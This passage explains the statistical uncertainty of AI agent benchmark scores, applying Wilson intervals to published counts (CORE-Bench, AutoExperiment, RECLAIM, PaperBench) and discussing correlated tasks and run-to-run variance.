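A score from a few dozen tasks can differ considerably from what the agent would achieve on many similar ones. Nadgir and colleagues express this with the Wilson interval. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The first row below is theirs, and the others apply the same formula to published counts.

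| Result | Successes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex | 38 of 39 | 97% | 87% to 99.5% |
| AutoExperiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one function removed | 31 of 85 | 36% | 27% to 47% |
| RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, code and weights released | 14 of 34 | 41% | 26% to 58% |
| RECLAIM, Muse Spark 1.2, no code | 5 of 33 | 15% | 7% to 31% |
| PAPERBENCHX, GPT-6 Astra, above 90% | 13 of 93 | 14% | 8% to 22% |

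The formula treats tasks as independent, which makes the AutoExperiment interval too narrow. The benchmark's 85 functions come from four papers, and an agent that can't run one paper's code fails all of that paper's tasks. With *m* tasks per paper and a correlation ρ between them, *n* tasks carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were only 0.1, the 85 functions would count as about 28 independent tasks.

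Agents also give different results when they repeat the same task. Averaging *k* runs reduces this variation but not the uncertainty from having few papers:

variance of the score ≈ (variance between tasks)/*n* + (variance between runs)/(*nk*)

In the social-science benchmark, Codex's score ranged from 58.4% to 65.3% across three runs, and Claude Code's from 92.6% to 94.5%. Most published scores don't include a range. On the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, 47 of the 49 entries come from a single run. Salunkhe and colleagues also ran each agent once per paper. They interpret only large gaps and don't rank agents with similar rates, citing work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus on randomness in agent evaluations.

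On PaperBench, AiScientist scored an average of 4.3 points higher than GPT-5.5 under Codex across 20 papers. It was ahead on 14 of them, and the differences ranged from 17.5 points behind to 21.5 ahead. A 95% interval for the average, calculated from the 20 differences, runs from −0.3 to 8.9 points, so another set of papers might have put the two agents level. Settling the matter would take more papers, but nobody is likely to add many because each rubric takes several weeks of expert work.
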